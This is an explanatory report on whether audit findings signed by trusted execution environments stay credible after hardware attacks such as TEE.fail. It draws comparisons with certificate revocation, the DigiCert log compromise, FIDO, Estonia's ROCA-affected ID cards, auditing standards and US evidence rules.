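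A record of the certificate still doesn't show who controlled the server. Intel has published a format in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a given platform. According to the Ritual essay, a factory reset gives the platform a new identifier and invalidates old statements. If the reset also replaced the certification key, an owner could reset the platform to shut out anyone who had stolen the old key before installation. The software tools for these statements had not been released when the essay appeared.

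### Copies of Intel's own data

An auditor's archive of Intel's version tables and revocation lists is a single private copy, but Intel signs the files, so anyone else could keep copies and prove that they came from Intel.

In 2023, after Downfall, developers of blockchain systems that use TEEs found that Intel's service returned different tables for the same processor type depending on whether the request used capital or small letters. One was the new table and the other was the old, insecure one. A verifier that received the old table could have detected this only by saving the table and comparing it with other people's. The developers also noticed that no independent public archive of this data existed. They tried to save a copy in the Internet Archive, but the service's web addresses didn't work with it.

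They proposed a public mirror that would collect the tables, timestamp them and perhaps store them on a blockchain. The mirror would preserve old tables after Intel withdrew them and reveal whether Intel had signed conflicting versions. For the payments report, it would let a regulator confirm which tables existed on 1 September 2025 without relying on the auditor's copy.

The timestamps matter because Intel's certificates expire too. The certificate behind Intel's version tables was due to expire on 21 May 2025. Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked about it on Intel's forum, and Intel issued a replacement. A table signed under the old certificate is easier to defend in 2030 if a timestamp shows it existed while the certificate was still valid.

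The service that supplies the data changes as well. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel gave 30 April 2026 as the end date for two older versions of the service. Auditors could combine the mirror with a log of their reports. The design by Birkholz and colleagues requires a log service to keep enough information for others to repeat the checks it made at registration, including any collateral those checks used. If the log checked each audit report against Intel's tables before registering it, the log would therefore have to keep the tables needed to verify that report.

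## How have other signing systems treated past signatures after a compromise?

People had to decide whether to trust old signatures long before anyone forged an attestation report. Software publishers have had signing keys stolen, and in 2017 a chip flaw cast doubt on more than half of Estonia's identity cards. Those responsible usually picked a date and continued to accept signatures made before it. Their reasons for choosing the date and trusting earlier signatures varied, and only some apply to attested audits.

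### Revoked certificates and signed software

A software publisher signs its programs so that a computer can check who made them. A company called a certificate authority issues an X.509 certificate confirming that the signing key belongs to the publisher. If a thief gets the key, the authority revokes the certificate. But if computers then rejected every signature made with that key, programs the publisher had signed years before the theft would stop installing.

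X.509 revocation lists can give two dates for a revoked certificate. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008) defines the revocation date as the day the authority processed the revocation. An optional field, the invalidity date, gives the known or suspected date of the key compromise.

Suppose a publisher signs a program in March, a thief takes the key in June and signs malware with it in July, and the certificate authority revokes the certificate in August. Both signatures have trusted timestamps. A computer that uses the August revocation date as the cutoff will accept the malware, while one that uses an invalidity date in June will reject the malware and still accept the program from March.

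This works only if the computer reads the second field, and the standard allows software to ignore it. According to a September 2021 message on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum (2021), where certificate authorities and software makers agree on rules, Windows treats the revocation date as the effective one. Windows had run into errors with revocation lists from an authority that put the earlier date in the invalidity field. According to a later message to the forum, authorities handled this in two ways. Sectigo, perhaps alone, backdated the revocation date itself because of requirements it had received in private emails many years before.

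Cooper advises against backdating. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, nevertheless tells authorities to backdate a website certificate's revocation if they learn that the key was compromised earlier, because some software treats the revocation date as the first day of the compromise. Backdating gives the right result for the July malware, but the revocation list no longer shows when the authority acted, so someone reading it years later can't tell whether a company that accepted the malware in July had any warning.

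Intel's revocation lists for SGX and TDX platforms also use X.509, so they can record the date of a compromise. Intel will rarely know that date, although the researchers who ran the TEE.fail bot could have supplied it for their key.

Under Cooper's standard, an authority only has to list revoked certificates that haven't expired. If someone steals the payments server's key and nobody notices until after its certificate expires, the revocation may never appear on a list.

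### A certificate log that may have lost its key

Under a system called Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit website certificates to public append-only logs. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority usually embeds in the certificate. In 2020, the Chrome browser required embedded timestamps from at least two logs that were in good standing when the authority issued the certificate. At least one of those logs still had to be in good standing when Chrome checked the certificate.

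On the evening of 2 May 2020, an attacker used newly disclosed flaws in Salt, a server management program, to break into the servers of CT2, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reported the break-in for DigiCert the next day. The attacker was running other services on the machines and didn't seem to realise that the log's signing key was accessible. DigiCert couldn't rule out that the attacker had taken the key, so Rowley thought it best to assume that they had.

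Rowley proposed distrusting every timestamp issued after 5 p.m. US Mountain time on 2 May, two hours before the break-in. The last tree head known to be good dated from that time. A tree head is a signed summary of everything in the log, so it can show that an entry was already there. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) used the same cut-off and advised authorities to replace any later timestamps.

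Chrome set the cut-off a day later. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that embedded timestamps would count if dated before 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log stopped accepting entries. Corey Bonnell, who read the announcement, pointed out that the attacker might have had the key for about 24 hours before then.

O'Brien replied that the date didn't depend on when, or whether, anyone had misused the key. Chrome could have chosen 2 May, or a date months earlier when DigiCert installed the vulnerable software. Either date would have broken certificates that authorities had issued in good faith, and neither would have protected users, because every certificate with a CT2 timestamp also had one from a log in good standing. Removing CT2 from Chrome entirely would have broken millions of certificates.

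A thief with CT2's key could have signed a timestamp dated April, and Chrome would have counted it as one of the two it required. The thief would still have needed a timestamp from a second log, and getting one legitimately would have put the certificate on public record.

Chrome was stricter with log timestamps that websites send separately during each connection. From 19 May it accepted none of these from CT2, whatever their date, because they have to come from a log that is in good standing at the time of the connection. An embedded timestamp only had to have been good when the authority issued the certificate. The stricter rule caused little disruption, since a website could get a replacement timestamp from another log.

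### FIDO security keys

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, sets standards for logging in with hardware instead of passwords. Its system resembles TEE attestation more closely than the others do, because the hardware signs a statement about itself. When a user registers an authenticator, such as a USB security key, with a website, the device creates a key pair for that account. It then proves what model it is by signing the new public key with an attestation key that the manufacturer built in. Later logins use only the account key.

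The Alliance publishes a signed list of authenticator models and their status. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2018), a draft of the specification, defines these codes for security problems:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS | Malware can use the device without the user's consent |
| ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE | Someone has compromised an attestation key for this model |
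| USER_KEY_REMOTE_COMPROMISE | A weakness exposes account keys, for example because they are predictable |
| USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE | Someone holding the device can extract account keys |
| REVOKED | Nobody should trust the model for any purpose, for example because it has a deliberate backdoor |

FIDO's codes describe what kind of failure occurred, while Intel's statuses mostly describe how well patched a platform is. FIDO has a code for keys that an attacker can extract from a device in their possession, and Intel has no equivalent.

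FIDO Alliance's *Enhancing Compliance and User Experience with Major Updates* describes a later update that added a "retired" status for models that are no longer supported. This lets a website distinguish an old model from a broken one, which is harder with Intel's tables.

The draft leaves each website to decide what to do about devices that users have already registered. Jayawickrama (2022) raised the question in *MDS Validations during Authentication*, a post to a mailing list for FIDO developers. Thomas Duboucher suggested in reply that a website could revoke every registered device of the affected model and notify the users. John Bradley preferred a narrower response. Manufacturers typically put the same attestation key in a batch of about 100,000 devices, so a website that has kept each device's attestation certificate needs to consider only the affected batch. Bradley added that even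 within that batch, a website may not want to revoke registrations from before the compromise.

Lundberg (2019) argued in a discussion of the web login standard that stealing an attestation key doesn't expose the account keys that devices have already created, and that only attestations made after the theft lose their value.

Lundberg's argument is sound if the website's operator knows when the theft happened. The operator knows when each user registered, because the website's own server took part. The date of the theft is less certain, since under the draft it is to be given only "if known". Each status also has a date, but that is the day the code was set. A website that used that date as its cut-off would keep any fake registrations made between the theft and the announcement.

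The draft describes a separate list of rogue authenticators for some devices with anonymous attestation. Each entry contains the device's secret key, so the Alliance can list a device only after learning its key.

Duboucher's response is practical because a user can register another device in a few minutes. The payments company can't repeat its audit as easily if it has deleted the logs. Yubico's *Vulnerability remediation implementation guidance* recommends marking a vulnerable credential as inactive instead of deleting it, so the website keeps a record. A regulator could treat a doubtful audit finding in the same way.

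### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public and private services and to sign documents with legal force. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon chips, including those in the cards, generated weak RSA keys. The flaw became known as ROCA. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. To save time, the chip chose primes with a particular structure:

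```
N = p × q
p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)
```

Here N is the public number and p and q are the secret primes. M is a fixed product of small primes, so an attacker who knows M only has to find k and a. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, explains that the attacker tries values of a and, for each, uses a known algorithm to look for k. With the original M, trying all of the roughly 2^254 values would be infeasible. The researchers found that a smaller divisor of M also works, which reduces the search to about 2^34 values. Breaking one 2048-bit key would take about 140 years of processor time and cost about $1,000 in electricity. The attacker needs only the card's public key.

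The researchers reported a flaw in the ID-card chip to the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) on 30 August 2017. RIA announced the problem on 5 September in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), describing the risk as theoretical and saying that all operations with the cards were still valid. EDRi, a digital rights group that had criticised the government's handling of the case, notes in its *Estonian eID article* (2017) that RIA considered the risk too small to justify cancelling the cards.

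Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November, after the researchers published their work. *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017) reports that Prime Minister Jüri Ratas explained that the government knew of no identity theft, but that the threat "has become real". According to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), the flaw affected cards issued from October 2014 to 25 October 2017, so Estonia kept issuing flawed cards for eight weeks after learning of the problem.

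Suspension is reversible, unlike revocation. Cardholders could update their cards from a home computer and get new keys of a type the flaw didn't affect. They had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March 2018, and the government then revoked the certificates of the almost 300,000 remaining cards. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says other countries with affected cards had revoked the certificates without suspending them first. It estimates that at least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw. RIA had expected to hear of such problems from vendors or through international channels, but both failed, and it learned of this one from the researchers.

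The suspension stopped people from making new signatures with the flawed keys but didn't invalidate existing signatures. Cybernetica explains that legally binding digital signatures in Estonia have always had timestamps, so people can prove that a signature was made before information about the flaw became available. The cutoff for this purpose is the disclosure of the flaw, although the first weak keys were three years older. Someone who discovered the flaw privately in 2016 could have forged a signature that Estonia would still treat as genuine.

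Estonia was even more lenient in a separate case involving about 12,500 cards. The manufacturer had broken the rules by generating some private keys outside the chip, where whoever generated them could have kept a copy and used it without the card or its PIN. The authorities invalidated the certificates, but ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* quotes an RIA official who knew of no misuse and declared all earlier signatures legal and valid, including votes in elections. That decision rested on the absence of known misuse, and presumably on trust in the manufacturer. Timestamps couldn't support it, because a copied key would have been available from the day the manufacturer made the card.

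### Applying the same rules to the payments audit

Each system had something to rely on besides the old signature itself. The payments report may not.

| System | Where the line falls | What supports earlier signatures | The payments report under the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software | The known or suspected date of the theft | A timestamp from before that date | No date of theft to compare it with |
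| DigiCert's log | The moment the log stopped accepting entries | A timestamp from a second log | Fails, because only one processor signed it |
| FIDO, on Lundberg's argument | The date of the theft | The website's own record of the registration | The regulator may have a record of receipt, but no date of theft |
| Estonia's cards | Disclosure of the flaw | Timestamps, and no known misuse | Passes if independent evidence dates it to before 28 October 2025 |

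The payments report does best under Estonia's rule, but that rule worked partly because a forged signature has a victim. If somebody had used a cardholder's key to sign away a flat, the cardholder would sooner or later have objected, so the absence of complaints from hundreds of thousands of cardholders is evidence, though not proof, that nobody forged signatures. When an audit finding is forged, the company wanted the clean result and the regulator has no reason to question it, so the absence of complaints is very weak evidence that a finding is genuine.

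The cost of forgery also protected Estonia more than it protects attested audits. Breaking the keys of all 760,000 suspended cards, at $1,000 each, would have cost about $760 million. With TEE.fail, spending under $1,000 once is enough to forge any number of reports. But even in Estonia, the cost protected the system as a whole better than any particular signature, because someone after one valuable property could have afforded $1,000. A company that wants to forge one audit finding can also afford that amount.

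Rules based on the date of the theft depend on someone reporting it honestly. A software publisher whose key has been stolen usually wants the authority to know, because the thief's malware appears under the publisher's name. But the payments company itself may have extracted the key, and then it would not report the theft.

A company that does report a theft could choose a convenient date. If it reported that a thief took the server's key on 15 September 2025, the clean finding of 1 September would remain valid. If the finding had been unfavourable, the company could report a theft in August and argue that the finding was forged. An auditor should therefore not accept the machine owner's date of compromise without other evidence.

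Chrome's rule avoids this problem. O'Brien explains that Chrome can't tell whether a log misbehaved by accident or deliberately, so it treats nearly every incident as deliberate. The rule's protection comes from the second log and works even if the operator of the first is the forger. An audit signed by two vendors' processors would have similar protection if the relying party insisted on both reports, because the company would have to forge both. Nobody can add a second signature to the payments report now unless the audited logs still exist and somebody repeats the audit.

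Estonia's rule suits an attested audit better when the auditor controls the server and has recorded its certificate. Like the cardholder, the auditor could then recognise a report it never made and would have good reason to object.

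## What do audit standards, certification schemes and courts require?

Professional standards set out what auditors should do when they learn, after signing a report, of a fact that would have changed it. Those steps fit a hardware flaw fairly well. Courts have separate rules on when to admit evidence from a machine. In Massachusetts, judges excluded almost eight years of results from one model of breathalyser because a police laboratory had certified the machines badly and withheld the records. None of these texts mentions trusted execution environments, so how they would apply to the payments audit is an inference.

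### Facts that come to light after the report

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, auditors have no duty to go on investigating once they have signed a report. The duty returns when they hear of something that they would have looked into if they had heard of it during the audit. The steps are then:

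1. Find out as soon as practicable whether the information is reliable and whether the fact already existed on the date of the report. The auditor discusses this with the client's management or board and asks for their help.
2. Decide whether the report would have been different if the auditor had known.
3. Decide whether anybody who relies on the report, or is likely to, would consider the information important. The time since publication counts here.
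4. If so, advise the client to tell those people, and check that it does.
5. If the client refuses, warn every member of its board. Then tell the client to stop using the report, and tell regulators and any other known users not to rely on it.

If the effect is soon clear, the client publishes revised accounts with a revised audit report. If the investigation will take a long time, the client tells people not to rely on the old report and says that a revised one will follow.

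The duty begins only when auditors hear of a problem, so it depends on their following the news. No one would have learned of TEE.fail by rechecking the payments report.

Suppose the payments auditor does hear of TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. The information is reliable, since the researchers published their method and Intel lists the server's processor as affected. The fact also existed on 1 September, because the processor had the weakness from the time it was made.

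The second step is harder because the auditor has learned only that somebody could have forged the attestation, not that somebody did. But if the attestation was the only evidence that the query ran, the possibility of forgery is enough, because an auditor who knew in September how cheaply a skilled person could forge it would have asked for more evidence or added a warning. If the auditor's own staff had run the server, they would have known that the query ran, and the audit report might not have changed.

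The regulator has the finding on file, so somebody is still relying on it. With company accounts, this problem tends to shrink as newer accounts replace older ones. Under AS 2905, a client generally has to revise only its most recent accounts, even if the error began years earlier. But an audit of the agent's payments in 2026 wouldn't replace the finding about its payments in 2025.

The procedure starts by asking the client to tell everyone, which is awkward here because the client is the party with a reason to forge. The auditor's power to go to the regulator partly makes up for this. The auditor's notice should be precise and factual, and should not comment on anyone's conduct or motives. The payments auditor could therefore write that the attestation alone no longer shows that the query ran on the company's logs.

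A rumour would be harder for the auditor to act on than TEE.fail, which the auditor can confirm from published research without the company's help. If a former employee says that the company extracted its server's key, and the company refuses to let anybody investigate, the auditor may tell the regulator about the unconfirmed claim only if the auditor believes that the audit finding is likely to be misleading and that nobody should rely on it.

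### International standards and audits of other subjects

Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing instead. ISA 560 covers facts discovered later, and New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) adopted it with small changes as *ISA (NZ) 560* (2011). Its steps resemble the American ones. The auditor discusses the fact with management, determines whether the accounts need amending and asks what management intends to do. If management amends them, the auditor reviews how it has informed everyone who received the old version. The new audit report must refer to the earlier one and to a note that explains the change. If management does nothing, the auditor gives a warning and then tries to prevent people from relying on the report.

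The auditor has to respond if the fact *may* have caused a change to the report. This is a lower threshold than in the American standard, AS 2905, which requires a response only if the fact *would* have affected the report. TEE.fail easily meets the lower threshold for any finding that depends on a TDX attestation.

XRB also distinguishes events that provide evidence of conditions on the date of the accounts from those that provide evidence of later conditions. TEE.fail has elements of both, because the weakness existed before the payments report but the instructions for exploiting it were published afterwards. An auditor with independent proof of the report's date could reasonably argue that publishing the instructions doesn't affect the report.

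ISAE 3000 is the closest international standard for a finding about an AI agent's payments, because it covers assurance on subjects other than financial accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants publishes it as *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). People who aren't accountants can also use it if they state which quality rules they follow and those rules are at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

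ISAE 3000 covers later-discovered facts in a single paragraph. The practitioner (whoever carries out the engagement) must "respond appropriately" to a fact that may have changed the report if known at signing, but does not have to perform new procedures after that. The payments auditor must therefore respond to TEE.fail but can largely decide how.

The standard requires more when doubts arise before the practitioner signs the report. A practitioner who doubts the reliability of evidence must decide what to change or add in order to resolve the doubt. Practitioners who can't get enough evidence must qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Where appropriate, the report must describe any significant inherent limitations of the method.

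These requirements especially affect anyone who signs a finding based on TDX today, because TEE.fail and DDRop are public. An auditor in December 2026 could hardly treat the attestation as sufficient without knowing who had access to the server. The audit report should probably also state that the finding assumes nobody extracted the server's key or tampered with its memory.

The practitioner must also ask the client to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of, and may ask for further written statements. For example, the practitioner could ask the payments company to state that nobody had opened the server. A dishonest company would sign this too, but the statement would put a named person on record, and the practitioner must compare it with the other evidence.

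In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own standards for such engagements. *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a guide for practitioners, lists subsequently discovered facts among the matters that the AICPA's examination standard covers. The AICPA has been revising these standards, and its *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026) gives 30 June 2026 as the deadline for comments.

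Older American rules for this kind of work were much weaker. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, which applied until the end of 2016, a practitioner who learned of a condition that might have affected a report "may wish to consider" the guidance for financial audits. Under the PCAOB's stricter *Attestation Standard No. 2*, an auditor who finds a deficiency after issuing a review report should act on it, unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report.

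Auditors also have a financial reason to disclose what they learn. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Responding to Subsequent Discovery of Fact*, third parties bring about a quarter of the audit claims against accounting firms in the AICPA's liability insurance programme. A regulator or customer who relied on the payments finding and later discovered that the auditor had known about TEE.fail for a year would have an obvious reason to complain.

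### When the evidence was too weak

A hardware flaw weakens the auditor's evidence about the payments but is not itself a fact about them, so the new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, due to take effect on 15 December 2026, may be a better model. It applies when somebody identifies a deficiency in an audit after the report is out. An auditor who didn't have enough appropriate evidence for the opinion should now get it or, if that isn't possible, use the procedure in AS 2905 to stop people from relying on the report.

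For the payments audit, this would mean first trying to repair the evidence, either by running the query again if the logs still exist or by comparing a sample of payments with bank records and human approvals. If neither is possible, the auditor would tell the regulator to stop relying on the finding, even though nobody had shown it to be false. This approach avoids having to prove a forgery that may have left no traces.

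However, the new standard may not strictly apply. It covers "engagement deficiencies", which the PCAOB defines in a separate standard on quality control. An auditor who followed every requirement in September 2025, and relied on hardware that the public had no specific reason to doubt, may not have been deficient. In that case, the new standard would only be a model for what to do.

The current version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* covers procedures that were necessary at the time of the audit but that the auditor omitted. It doesn't cover TEE.fail, since no ordinary check in September 2025 would have revealed it. It might cover the payments server's missing patches, because the server was already OutOfDate under Intel's early version table on the day of the audit. If a careful auditor would have checked that table, relying on the default one was an omission that the auditor should address whether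 or not anyone ever used TEE.fail.

### Authenticity, reliability and weight in court

If the payments company is sued in a US federal court and offers the attested finding in its defence, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires it to first produce enough evidence to support the conclusion that the report is what the company claims. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process that produced the report and show that it gives an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. A person still has to vouch for the process, because the processor's signature doesn't count as this certification.

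*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the authenticity standard as low. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. A record that meets the standard may still be unreliable, and the note to Rule 902(13) expressly leaves parties free to object on that ground.

This distinction separates the two main attacks on TDX. A report forged with TEE.fail is inauthentic because the quoting enclave on the named server never signed it. With DDRop, the server does sign the report, so it is authentic in a narrow sense, but its contents are false. An expert who testified only that the signature was genuine would not address the objection that a DDRop report's contents are false.

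The judge decides whether the jury may see a piece of evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Because the standard for authenticity is low, a judge might well admit the payments report even after TEE.fail, if an auditor testified about how attestation works. The other side could then call an expert to explain how cheaply somebody could have forged the report, and the jury might give it little weight.

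The company would face a stricter test if its own expert based an opinion on the report. Rule 702 requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable. According to Furman, many courts had been treating this requirement as a question of weight, which led to a 2023 amendment. A judge applying the rule properly would have to consider TEE.fail before the jury heard the expert.

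Courts sometimes exclude evidence that something is easy to fake. In *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 decision that Furman's committee cites, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message. Nobody had tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in that case.

The committee is also working on a rule for deepfakes, 901(c), which takes a similar approach. A party that alleges fabrication would first have to offer evidence that could support such a finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to an attestation forged with a stolen key.

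If a court nevertheless used the same approach for the payments report, the company's opponent would usually fail at the first step, because these attacks leave few traces and the company controls many of the records that might show them. This approach would be too generous to the company. People normally believe a text message without thinking it impossible to fake, but the main reason to believe an attestation is that it is hard to forge. Evidence that this kind of report can be forged is therefore directly relevant to whether the court should believe it, even if nothing suggests that the company forged this one.

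### The stalled rule on machine evidence

A rule specifically for machine-generated evidence has been under discussion for several years. The committee was concerned about people who present a computer's conclusions without understanding them, such as a witness who pressed the button on a facial recognition system. Rule 702's reliability requirements don't clearly apply if no expert testifies, so the proposed Rule 707 would have applied them to the machine's output.

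The proposal was open for comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* by the law firm Proskauer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary.

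On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and revised the draft for further study. The committee above it agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated by mid-May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed either rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

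Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks American courts can mostly handle AI evidence under existing rules. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he identifies a gap in those rules when non-expert witnesses repeat an AI system's conclusions. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

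The revised Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover the payments finding even if it became law. It applies to artificial intelligence, defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The payments query only searches a log for missing approvals, and the hardware only signs the result. An AI agent made the payments, but that doesn't make the query AI. The original wording might have covered the finding. The revised rule might also have covered it if the audit program had used a language model to judge whether each payment was properly approved.

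The committee's note to the draft is still useful because it lists what a judge should consider: whether independent people had evaluated the system, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce the output. The payments finding is strong on records if the auditor archived the report and the verification collateral, but weak on reproduction if the company has deleted the logs.

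Rule 901(b)(9) could change. Professor Imwinkelried has called for abolishing it, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines a sample of court opinions in response. For now, the rule remains one of the main ways an attested finding could reach a federal jury.

### How Massachusetts excluded its breath tests

Massachusetts police began using the Draeger Alcotest 9510 breathalyser in June 2011. The Office of Alcohol Testing, a small unit of the state police laboratory, had to certify every machine once a year. The certificates gave people who had never seen a machine a reason to trust its results, roughly as Intel's version tables do for attestations.

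Until September 2014 the office had no written procedure for this work, and its scientists learned the method by word of mouth. Defendants in about 600 drink-driving cases jointly challenged the results. In February 2017 the judge found that the machine itself could give reliable results, but that the office's method of certifying it had not been reliable before the written procedure existed.

The defendants then discovered that the office had hidden evidence from the court. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) recounts that the judge had ordered the office to hand over all its certification worksheets. It produced 1,976, of which only eleven recorded a failed calibration, and withheld another 432 that recorded failures. The unit's supervisor said the failures proved nothing because every machine had eventually passed before going into use.

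The judge lengthened the excluded period in January 2019 and fixed its end date that July. The 2023 ruling kept the same dates but made it easier for people already convicted to reopen their cases:

| Ruling | Results excluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2017 | From machines certified between 1 June 2011 and 14 September 2014, unless prosecutors proved a particular machine reliable | No written procedure |
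| 9 January 2019 | From June 2011 until the office met seven conditions | Withheld worksheets |
| 29 July 2019 | From machines certified before 18 April 2019 | The office had met the conditions by that date |
| 26 April 2023 | From tests between 1 June 2011 and 18 April 2019, in any pending or future prosecution | Misconduct that affected about 27,000 defendants |

The seven conditions concerned the office's conduct more than the breathalysers. The office had to submit an accreditation application that was likely to succeed, adopt rules on disclosing evidence, train its staff in those rules and publish the documents. According to the Massachusetts District Court's *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2019), the office met the last condition on 18 April 2019, when it put information about the accreditation requirements on a public website. The end date therefore doesn't mark an improvement in the machines'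 accuracy.

The 2023 ruling let defendants challenge their convictions without proving that misconduct had affected their own case, but those who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about it. Lindsay Hallinan, whose appeal led to the ruling, met this standard. Her result of 0.23 percent was almost three times the legal limit, and her lawyer had advised her that it made the case unwinnable.

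### What the breathalyser rulings would mean for an attestation

Massachusetts dated the problem from the day the machines came into use, while Estonia dated the flaw in its identity cards from the day it became public. Under the Massachusetts approach, the payments report would be excluded even with a timestamp from 1 September 2025, because TDX servers of that kind have always had the weakness.

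The strict rule made sense for the breathalysers because a poor calibration procedure can distort any result without anybody intending it. TEE.fail, by contrast, does not make honest attestations less accurate, and a result is false only if someone attacked it. Estonia's approach is the better fit for a report with independent proof of its date. The 2017 ruling is a good model for a report that first appeared after the attack was public. Under that model, the court presumes that the report is unreliable, but whoever wants to use it may prove otherwise.

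The longer exclusion from 2019 onwards is a poor precedent for a hardware flaw alone. The court had already treated results under the written procedure as presumptively reliable, but it extended the exclusion because the office had hidden evidence and denied the defendants a fair hearing. A chip maker that keeps a flaw secret for a few months while it prepares a fix has done nothing comparable. An auditor who saved only the successful verification results would come closer. A company that ran its audit five times and published only the clean result could offer the same excuse as the supervisor, that only the final pass counts.

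It also matters who benefits. The Massachusetts courts were protecting defendants from evidence that the state had produced and was using against them. An employee of the payments company would have a similar claim to protection if prosecutors offered an attested finding against them. The company is in a different position when it offers its own clean finding, and it would be odd to presume in its favour that nobody tampered with a server it controlled.

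In the 2019 order, the judge also based exclusion on the date the office had last certified the machine, although prosecutors wanted to use the date of the breath test. A test in May 2019 on a machine certified the previous November was therefore still excluded. The 2023 ruling and the court's notice to affected people, *Information concerning the breathalyzer test used in your court case*, instead describe the period by the date of the test.

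The 2019 approach is sounder for attestations. If a server hasn't installed Intel's fix, a report it signs the day after the fix is released is no better than one from the day before, so reports should be judged by the state of the machine that signed them. For TEE.fail, this approach gives no end date, because Intel has released no fix and a server from 2027 with the same processor will have the same weakness.

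When the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided against a general dismissal of drink-driving cases, it compared them with the cases affected by earlier scandals at the state's drug laboratories. Prosecutors usually have no drug case without a laboratory certificate showing that the substance is an illegal drug. In a drink-driving case without a breath test, they may still have the officer's observations, a blood test or the driver's statements. The payments company's attested finding is like the breath test, one piece of evidence among several, as long as the company keeps its logs, bank statements and approval records. If the company deletes those records, the finding becomes much more like the drug certificate, because there is little other evidence to rely on.

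## Which past results can still count as evidence?

After a hardware flaw becomes public, a relying party with old attested results has three options. It can reject every result from an affected platform, accept every result that was valid when issued, or judge each result by the risk that somebody falsified it. People have mostly taken these positions while settling other questions, so the sources tend to only imply a position on past audit results.

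### Reject every result from an affected platform

If the machine's owner can forge the report, a clean finding is little better evidence than the owner's word, which the regulator would never have accepted. An investigation will rarely show whether a report was forged, because the attacks leave few traces. If the same rule applies to every company, the regulator also doesn't have to explain why it believed one and not another, and companies have a reason to keep their logs in case they must repeat an audit.

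Imamura's rule for reissuing certificates implies this position for any flaw that leads to a TCB recovery. Asad and colleagues imply it for a single AMD chip, because they tell verifiers not to trust a revoked signing key and make no exception for reports the chip signed earlier. The Massachusetts courts went furthest in practice when they excluded almost eight years of breath tests, but they were responding to misconduct, not a flaw in the machines.

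The main problem is that a strict regulator would have to reject every TDX result so far, including this week's, because TEE.fail affects every TDX-capable processor since the 4th-generation Xeon, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Moving the audits to AMD wouldn't help much, since Shen and Qin's attack and *Mior* together cast doubt on all three generations of processors with SEV-SNP.

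The rule would also help some wrongdoers. A company with a damaging finding on file could extract its own server's key, publish it, and ask the regulator to reject everything the server had signed.

### Accept every result that was valid when issued

An attack in 2027 can't change what a processor computed in 2025. Asad and colleagues note that a report won't show an exploit that happens after it is made. They mean this as a limit of attestation, but it also means that a later exploit doesn't make an earlier true report false. Regulators and customers also act on audit findings. If regulators reopened licensing decisions based on audits whenever researchers published an attack, every such licence would be uncertain.

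Estonia's treatment of old signatures implies this position, though that case involved identity cards. Among companies that use TEEs, Secret Labs, which develops Secret Network, comes closest to it. On the day TEE.fail became public, Secret Labs announced that users and node operators didn't need to do anything and that neither data nor funds were at risk. That was a judgement about a running network, so it only implies a view of past attestations. The announcement was also surprisingly calm, given that Chuang and colleagues had used TEE.fail to take a node's private key from a Secret Network enclave, and with it the network's master key.

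This position has two weaknesses. First, it works only for reports with independent evidence of their date, since a forger can backdate the others. Second, a forged report can pass verification. TEE.fail describes a forged TDX quote that received Intel's highest status, UpToDate, even though its measurements were nonsensical. Comparing those measurements with a real program's would have exposed the forgery, but the comparison would not catch a forged quote that used the real program's measurements.

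### Judge each result by its risk

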